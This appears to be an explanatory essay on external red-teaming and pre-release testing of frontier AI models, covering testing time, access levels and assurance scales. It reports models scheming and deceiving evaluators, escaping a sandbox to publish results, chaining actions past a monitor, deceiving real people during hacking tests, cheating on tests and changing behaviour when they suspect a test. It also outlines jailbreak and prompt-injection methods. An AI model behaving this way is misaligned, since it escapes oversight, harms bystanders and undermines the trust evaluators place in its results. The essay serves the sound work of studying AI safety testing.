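Later events partly changed Labenz's mind. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. When he tried his old prompts on it, the safeguards worked much better than those he had tested before. He concluded that he had seen an early stage of the work, as OpenAI had told him. Staff also acknowledged that they had learned from the first red team and would do some things differently. When he published his account, he gave the company "a ton of credit" for its overall approach to safety.

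He was still bothered by one finding, which he had submitted in the required format. It was a prompt that told GPT-4 to trick a person into revealing sensitive information, described the task as a crime, and warned the model that it could go to jail. Every version of GPT-4 complied until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo still did the task if he described it less bluntly. He emailed OpenAI after each update, and OpenAI thanked him each time.

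Labenz inferred that nobody had turned his prompt into a test that the model had to pass. He may be wrong, since a company can keep a test that its model fails. He also suggested that the problem might have been a low priority because criminals could already use freely available models for the same purpose. OpenAI had the finding for more than a year, and he never learned what the company had done with it.

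### Overruled doubts and short deadlines

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. In its account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its formal tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version.

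OpenAI described the hands-on checks as the work of internal experts, so this was not a case of a company ignoring outside red-teamers. It does show how test scores can outweigh testers' impressions in a release decision. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to back their unease when the other results were favourable. The company said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

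Outside testers can also be short of time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some tests, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Washington Post had reported a year earlier that staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and lawsuits have since cited rushed testing of that model. GPT-4o's outside red-teamers had much longer, from early March 2024 until late June, but the model launched on 13 May, so some of their work came too late to affect the launch.

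The blogger miclchen collected the published dates for other models in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and then checking parts of it. The time between the testers' results and the launch matters as much as the time they had for testing.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time for testing | Time left before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
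| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 3 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 6 days after preliminary results |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 3 or 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |

The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that a few days may be enough to repair a filter, but they are probably not enough to retrain a model and test it again. A serious problem found this late would therefore force the company to either delay the launch or go ahead with the problem unsolved.

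The known dates don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had a week to test GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then about three weeks for each of two later OpenAI releases. Many companies publish no dates, but most of the known testing periods are well short of the 20 business days given as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch, decided that the experiments it needed would take too long, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model without one. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo had roughly three days, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software company.

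### Whether an outsider can stop a launch

No outside tester is publicly known to have blocked the launch of a major AI model. Apollo came closest in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often in these tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either internally or to customers. Anthropic published the advice in its system card that May and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem.

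Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering verdict. The verdict's effect is unclear, because Apollo had objected to an unfinished version, which companies routinely keep working on, and Anthropic may already have been planning to fix the same behaviour. The advice was not binding, and Anthropic itself judged whether the later version was good enough.

Companies sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. But researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI had also released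 GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so it already had a strong model on the market.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the clearest power to halt a release, which it holds under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The testimony appears in a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns for OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission.

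Committee members are neither OpenAI employees nor outside testers. They serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help with oversight. All of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the two delays, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an outsider's finding prompted either of them.

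Government testers mostly depend on cooperation as well. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before deployment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The British institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, as a regulator, demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't give that power to the people who test models before launch.

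A veto would also need a rule about when to use it. The outside firm Gray Swan tried to hijack GPT-6 Astra with malicious instructions hidden in the material the model was working on. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody still has to decide whether 8.5 per cent is low enough. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that red-teaming should come with "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits that the company doesn't set for itself.

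OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't specify safeguards for a model with "critical" abilities, the highest level, because the company planned to add them before any model got that far. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI placed Astra at that level for hacking before it had updated the framework. An outside tester who found that Astra had reached that level could not have pointed to a published list of what OpenAI had to do next.

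## Which harms outside testers find and which they miss

Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of "novel risks" first among OpenAI's reasons for external red-teaming. A risk can be novel because testers find a new way to reach a harm that people already feared, or because they find a familiar harm in a new product. Much more rarely, testers find a *novel harm* in the strict sense, which is a kind of harm that the developer had not listed or looked for before testing began.

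Most of the well-documented findings are new ways to cause known harms. OpenAI already meant to block sexual images when testers got past DALL-E's defences with "visual synonyms". CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was ingenious, but the harm it exposed, taking over somebody's accounts, was already familiar. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from Microsoft's internal red team. A model that could read text and images usually refused typed illegal requests, but often complied when the text of the request was inside an image. Testers are well suited to this work because they know in advance what would count as success.

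Microsoft's team also connected a language model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs, creating a system that could talk a person through a scam in a realistic voice. Fraud is an old harm, but this form of it is new because one system can hold any number of conversations at once.

### The GPT-4o voice case

The best-known surprise from external red-teaming was that GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024, could imitate a user's voice. Many older voice assistants couldn't do this because they turned the user's speech into text, wrote an answer, and read it out in a fixed synthetic voice. GPT-4o used a single neural network to take in and produce sound, so it could speak in many voices, including the one it had just received as input.

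OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model was tested by more than 100 outsiders, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. In the first of four phases, ten people tested an early version that could handle only one exchange at a time. By the last phase, 65 people were holding real-time conversations with the model through the iPhone app.

During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered, without being asked to. OpenAI describes these instances only as rare.

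OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that used approved voices, which it had made with actors. It also built a separate program that listens while the model speaks and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, but about 4 per cent of its alarms in English and 5 per cent in other languages were false, so some users would have a conversation cut off for no reason. OpenAI acknowledged that the model itself could still slip into the wrong voice.

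Ahmad and colleagues count the discovery as a novel risk. OpenAI already knew that people could use copied voices for fraud, because it had studied that danger with Voice Engine, its earlier tool for imitating a voice from a short recording. In that kind of fraud, a criminal supplies the recording and asks for the imitation, but the testers found that GPT-4o could imitate an ordinary customer's voice by accident. This is probably best described as a familiar harm in a new product, with an unexpected cause. It is still closer to a novel harm than almost anything else outside red-teamers are publicly known to have found.

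Novel harms look rarer in hindsight than they are, because someone has usually written a paper about something similar. But testers also find few of them because of what companies ask them to look for.

### How widely companies look

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. One of their 65 criteria was a commitment to look for unknown risks, for instance through open-ended red-teaming. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on this criterion. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mention that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 describes a process for finding kinds of risk it hasn't already named. Most track two to four areas of risk, such as biological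 weapons and hacking.

These scores measure written promises, and a company can do more than it promises. OpenAI, for example, asked GPT-4o's testers to explore the model and look for new risks. But a company in a hurry can drop this kind of open-ended testing if its framework doesn't require it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that benchmarks can't fill this gap because they measure only harms that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, Microsoft's red team explores what could go wrong, helps to define the harm and then builds a way to measure it. The scam system came from this kind of work, after the team began to worry about how persuasive the newest models were.

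Another of the team's eight lessons is to start from what a product can do and where people will use it. The same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps somebody write a novel. An outsider who receives only the model, with no information about the product, can't easily follow this advice. Microsoft's team had worked on more than 100 products by October 2024, so it could apply what it learned on one to the next, which an outside expert hired for 20 hours can't do.

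Majumdar and colleagues object to testing only finished models. They want a much wider search that includes harms arising when models, users and their surroundings interact. They propose red-teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. During design, for example, before the system is built, the team would ask how people might come to rely on it too much. The proposal draws on experience in cybersecurity, and it is unclear how many more harms it would find in AI products.

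The research institute Data & Society made a related point in a policy brief titled *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. It later published the study by Singh and colleagues of public exercises in which participants could test only what a company had already built. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI cite the brief and agree that red-teaming is no "panacea". They add that the problem may get worse as models improve, because testers will need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer.

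### Harms that build up slowly

Even a tester with complete freedom will struggle to find a harm that takes months to develop. During early testing of GPT-4o, people used language that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." These instances seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it did not settle what might happen over longer periods and with a more varied group of users.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but a short test can reveal little about emotional dependence. The signs would appear in whom the person talks to, how they sleep, and what they do when the service is down. Each of the model's answers might be kind and sensible, so a tester who has to submit a prompt, an output and a risk rating has nowhere to record the problem. Testers faced a milder version of this difficulty with the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. They sensed that something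 was off but had no single terrible answer to point to.

Researchers can study some slow effects by methods other than red-teaming. Red-teamers worried that false information would be more persuasive when GPT-4o spoke it aloud with emotion. OpenAI separately surveyed more than 3,800 people to measure how persuasive the model's voice was on political questions. Recorded clips of the model shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as clips of human speakers, and conversations with it 65 per cent as much as conversations with people. When OpenAI asked again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared. This was good evidence about one kind of persuasion, but getting it required a planned experiment with a follow-up. Somebody might also confide in a chatbot for much longer than the week the study covered.

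### Harms to people who never use the product

Companies recruit red-teamers to play an attacker or a customer, but not a bystander harmed by someone else's use of the model. The loan applicants in the earlier example would never use the model themselves, and neither would a woman whose former partner uses an image generator to make fake photographs of her. Testers can imagine such people, and those with relevant experience may do it well, but the victims themselves are usually not among the testers.

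In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's own tests harmed the interests of bystanders. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI, during tests of their hacking abilities, tried to attack real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos wrongly treated a real open-source software project as related to its task and used false identities to try to persuade the person who ran it to accept malicious code.

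According to Obsolete, these were the first reported cases of AI models setting out on their own to deceive real people. Outside testers therefore found an important harm to non-users, but only by accident, and their testing harmed someone who had never agreed to take part.

### Long tasks and many agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what the company's tests missed. It describes a model that could work on one problem by itself for a very long time and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not caught.

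In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The task came from a public competition whose rules required entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's rules instead. Its isolated environment was supposed to prevent this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other competitors had already seen it and used the idea.

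In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. A monitor that examined one action at a time could not detect their combined effect. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. When it recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again.

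OpenAI's employees found these failures through internal use, so the episode isn't a direct test of what outsiders would have found. But outsiders would have faced the same difficulty with less time. A group with eight days to test a model can run many week-long tasks at once, but it doesn't have time to read what the model did, change the task, and run it again. The earlier tests also suited models that worked for shorter periods, so giving outsiders those tests would not have helped much.

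Failures can also arise when several agents interact. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, mentions tests of whether its agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests cover a danger that OpenAI has already thought of, and an open-ended simulation may find others. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, an article on the two models' system cards, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business for a year with instructions to maximise profit. The model lied to customers and fixed prices. The simulation let researchers observe long-term business conduct without waiting a year, but a simulation of a person's loneliness over the same period would be much less believable.

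### When a model suspects a test

Another problem is that the model may recognise even a well-chosen test. The UK institute AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

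The 96 per cent figure comes from one test of one model, and it doesn't mean that 96 per cent of that model's safety results are worthless. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that the situation is real, and behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model, looking for signs inside the network that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

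A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The researchers looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut these actions from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent for the model o3. But the models' written reasoning often included speculation that they were in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such thoughts and fell when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected a test.

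OpenAI got the opposite result in November 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

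Success apparently depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. This may be because a model checking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

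The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the two studies together rule out correcting for good behaviour under observation by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score, because the error can go either way. The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models, since those that scored higher on it also tended to do better in real use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may notice tests more often than researchers realise.

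### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a company draws requests at random from real use, the model treats them as real, and evaluators find no failures. How safe is the model?

Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which a completely clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

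(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent. Even a rate that low could mean many failures in a popular product, because it receives so many requests.

| Clean random trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 1.2 billion requests at that rate |
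|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 30,000 |
| 3.6 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 1,000 |

These are upper limits. The true number could be zero, but clean trials alone can't prove it. The row for 120,000 trials shows roughly how many answers a group the size of the GPT-4 red team could read if each member spent 40 hours reading one answer a minute.

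How much 30,000 failures matter depends on the harm they do. Giving 30,000 people a slightly wrong recipe is a minor problem, but a product that encourages 30,000 people to hurt themselves is a disaster. When the failure involves a weapon that could kill thousands, even one might be too many, and no feasible number of clean trials could rule it out.

### Why red-team results don't fit the formula

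Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble and change them when the model refuses, so the failure rate they find is higher than the rate in ordinary use. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, but that doesn't mean half of all sessions ended in a hijacking. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that OpenAI's automated adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for bad behaviour, have the same limitation.

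A clean red-team result can make a model look safer than it is. If testers try 10,000 variations of one trick and all of them fail, they have learned a lot about that trick, but they haven't run 10,000 independent trials, so the formula doesn't apply. The prompts also come from the areas that the company and its testers thought of, while users will write in other languages and moods, and for other purposes.

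Red-teamers also don't represent real attackers very well. A criminal may have months to work on an attack and can share it with thousands of people once it works. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That is an improvement, but every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

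Red-teaming can therefore show that a harm is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how often that harm will occur. To estimate frequency, OpenAI has started to use something closer to a random sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue that most pre-release evaluations cover too little, are unlike real use, and are easy for models to recognise as tests. In their method, researchers take past conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last answer, have the new model write another, and check the new answers for problems. After launch, they can compare their forecast with what happened.

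In tests on GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. It can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, as The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) explains. Behaviour just below that limit could still occur almost 6,000 times in 1.2 billion messages. The method also depends on conversations with an older product, so it would probably have missed GPT-4o's voice problem, because nobody had yet talked to a model like it.

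### The case for open-ended testing

These limits weaken claims that a red team has shown a model to be safe, but they are a much weaker argument against red-teaming itself. Open-ended testing finds surprises, some of which are unlikely to be on a list of things to test for. For example, GPT-4o's testers noticed that it sometimes spoke other languages with a foreign accent. OpenAI has also let anyone search for problems in gpt-oss through a public challenge.

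Outside testers sometimes find a problem while measuring something else. When the UK institute tested the hacking abilities of five models in 2026, all five broke the rules in some runs, unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The institute warned that its automated checks might have missed some cases. The idea that AI models cheat on tests wasn't new, but the finding made earlier scores for hacking ability harder to trust.

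The alternatives to external red-teaming also have gaps. Fixed tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but they cover only known problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replaying old conversations as a complement to red-teaming, but the replay needs data that only the company holds. Adversarial audits by AI agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records, but they don't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI accepts that it can't test a model in every situation it might encounter, and it combines several methods because they have different weaknesses.

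Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI dealt with this for its long-running model by giving it to a few people first, watching closely, and withdrawing it when something went wrong. This approach is sensible for failures that appear within days or weeks and leave a record on the company's computers. To find emotional dependence, or harm to people who have never used the product, a company would also have to ask people how they are doing.

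## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Outside evaluators can answer only the questions that the company gives them the means to investigate. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the model may lack the information, it may have the information but have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. These cases look the same to a customer, but only the first is still reassuring if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the model.

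Companies can give outside evaluators different levels of access to a model and the work behind it. The table starts with the access any customer has and ends with information about the company's own conduct.

| Access | A claim the evaluator can check | A claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | A known jailbreak no longer works | The model lacks the dangerous knowledge |
| Early checkpoint | The model already has a certain ability before launch | The released version will behave the same way |
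| Helpful-only model | The model fails at a dangerous task even when it tries | The safeguards would stop an attacker |
| Written reasoning | The model wrote nothing about being tested before it behaved well | The written reasoning is complete |
| Fine-tuning | A little extra training doesn't bring out a hidden ability | Nobody with more data and computers could bring it out |
| Internal weights | The model recognises a test even when it doesn't write so | Training rewarded it for spotting tests |
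| Training records | Training rewarded a certain kind of cheating | Staff follow the safety rules once training is over |
| Company practices | Staff ran every check that the safety framework requires | Those checks are enough |

A company doesn't have to grant these kinds of access in order. It might show its training records to an evaluator who can't fine-tune the model.

### Versions of the model

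OpenAI has given outsiders at least four kinds of access to a model, and each has a drawback. An early checkpoint leaves time to fix problems, but the model may change before launch, as GPT-4 did after Barnes's team tested it. A helpful-only version shows the extent of the model's abilities but not whether its safeguards work. It is also the version a criminal would most want to steal. The final checkpoint is the one customers will get, but it tends to be ready only shortly before launch. The released product has all its protections in place, but customers are already exposed to any flaw an evaluator finds, as they were with ChatGPT Agent.

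The settings matter as well as the version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, wants snapshots as close as possible to what customers will use, including the tools and reasoning settings.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model failed at a task or held back, although a model can leave out something that influenced its answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Access to internal models was an advance on testing models just before release, because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

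### Looking inside

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can multiply them along a particular answer to find out how likely the model is to give exactly that answer. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who can only read outputs would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer once, while calculating the probability takes one pass through the model. But each calculation covers only one wording, and the model could word the same dangerous advice in countless ways.

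Fine-tuning tests whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. If training on a few hundred examples is enough to get the model to help, it probably had the ability already. An evaluator with full access to the weights can also observe and change the activity inside the network. Anthropic did this to measure how often awareness of a test affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices. An outsider with only the model's answers could not have repeated the measurement. Apollo Research warns that models able to recognize tests could undermine the assessments that EU law and California's Senate Bill 53 call for.

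Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They wrote the paper partly because the EU's code of practice tells companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

- AL1 is *black-box* access, meaning that the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, with minimal information about the model. Charnock and colleagues think it may suit a minor update.
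- AL2 is *grey-box* access, which adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a limited view of the internals, with substantial information. It may suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 is *white-box* access, which adds full use of the internals, with comprehensive information. It may suit a step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the evaluator's result.

Early checkpoints, helpful-only models and raw reasoning all count as black-box access, the lowest level on this scale. So a company can give outsiders several things that customers never see and still be at that level.

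"Information" here covers the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. At the minimal end, a company might only confirm a claim, as when OpenAI attested during the GPT-5 evaluation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the comprehensive end, it would hand over full test reports and transcripts of its red-teaming, from which evaluators might discover that a reassuring score came from a badly run test. The levels tie model access and information together, but real arrangements often don't, and an evaluator may read confidential documents for weeks without ever getting access to the weights.

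### Time and scope

Even deep access is of little use if it ends too soon. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the more obvious problems. They must rely on tests they already have, and if one breaks, there may be no time to fix it and run it again. A rushed team may miss an ability because it set up the model's tools badly, or report a danger that more testing would have ruled out.

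miclchen lists a period of eight days in which SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. That is probably enough to run a prepared set of biology questions twice, and too little to invent a new kind of test for whatever looks odd in the answers. A longer period has its own problem, because the company may go on training the model while the evaluators work on an old version.

The scope of an evaluation can rule out a question no matter how much time the evaluators have. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR (2026) and a colleague from Redwood Research had six days on OpenAI's premises, under terms that excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

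### Apollo's case for examining training

Most outside evaluators test a model near the end of its training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to find *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it misbehaves only when it is likely to get away with it, and its developers don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model halfway through training might not yet meet both conditions. It might still write down its plan, or misbehave while people were obviously watching. Further training could then remove these visible signs and leave the goal, in which case an evaluator who arrives at the end will find nothing.

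Apollo proposes three kinds of inspection.

*Checkpoint evaluations* test versions of the model from different points in training. The company can run the outside evaluator's tests and send back the results, or it can let the evaluator work with the checkpoints directly. Direct access is better because the evaluator can follow up on strange answers.

In *data inspections*, evaluators examine what the model learned from and what it was rewarded for. A checkpoint evaluation might show that a model schemes in an artificial scenario, but not whether it did so in real training and was rewarded for it. The remedy also depends on the cause, since staff can delete one bad set of examples, but a slight pressure towards cheating across hundreds of training tasks is much harder to remove.

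*Process reviews* examine how staff responded when something went wrong. For example, staff might notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but repeating it every time the alarming reasoning returns may teach the model to hide that reasoning. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

There is some evidence that checkpoints differ in ways that matter. In July 2026 Apollo published a study of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. According to MINT Research, which publishes an AI newsletter, in one scenario about breaking a promise a late checkpoint sided with whatever was grading it over the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier checkpoint. But the bad behaviour grew during training, so a test at the end could have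 caught it. Apollo's argument depends on cases in which the signs of a goal fade while the goal remains, and Apollo says that schemers have not yet appeared outside experiments.

Alex Mallen, commenting on the proposal, thought it somewhat more plausible that a model would turn deceptive while in use than during training, in which case even perfect training records would miss it. Apollo itself is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to spot during training. It also intends to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in the answer. Still, the burden seems modest given the size of the danger. The assessments can run alongside training, so they need not cause the launch delays that are the usual complaint about tests of the final model.

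### How much confidence an assessment deserves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an outside assessment.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice |
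| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and wider coverage of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-2 focuses more on the company than AAL-1 does. A model that passes every test can still do harm if someone steals it or if staff use it internally with weak monitoring. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to interview staff and to see governance records and how the company divides its computing power. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a software update can make a correct conclusion misleading within days.

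AAL-4 is a very demanding standard. Even an evaluator who works on site with a staff login sees only what is on the systems the company has shown them. To rule out deception, they would have to know that there was no other training run and no second set of records, which is much harder than checking the records provided.

On this scale, the pre-release tests of 2023 to 2025 reached AAL-1 at best. The scale comes from people with a stake in such audits. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes them, and the contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. But the levels help readers interpret a company's announcements, because they separate how much an evaluator saw from how much it had to take on trust.

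### Employee-level access, promised and given

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". If evaluators could actually see what employees see, they would have most of the kinds of access listed in the table at the start of this section.

The companies' arrangements that autumn varied a great deal.

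| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Models, safety practices and risk management | Not stated | Six people for the whole company |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Training, and how staff build and deploy models | Not stated | Standards for access not yet settled |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI may withhold some material |
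| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | One training run |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the promise of external red-teaming. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers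 employee-level access*. On the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio do narrow reviews.

This arrangement has the main features of AAL-2, but six people can't read everything a large company writes down. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that such a team would spend most of its capacity "just keeping up". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors in large banks. Krell preferred six evaluators to none, but he replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors, with decades of established procedure.

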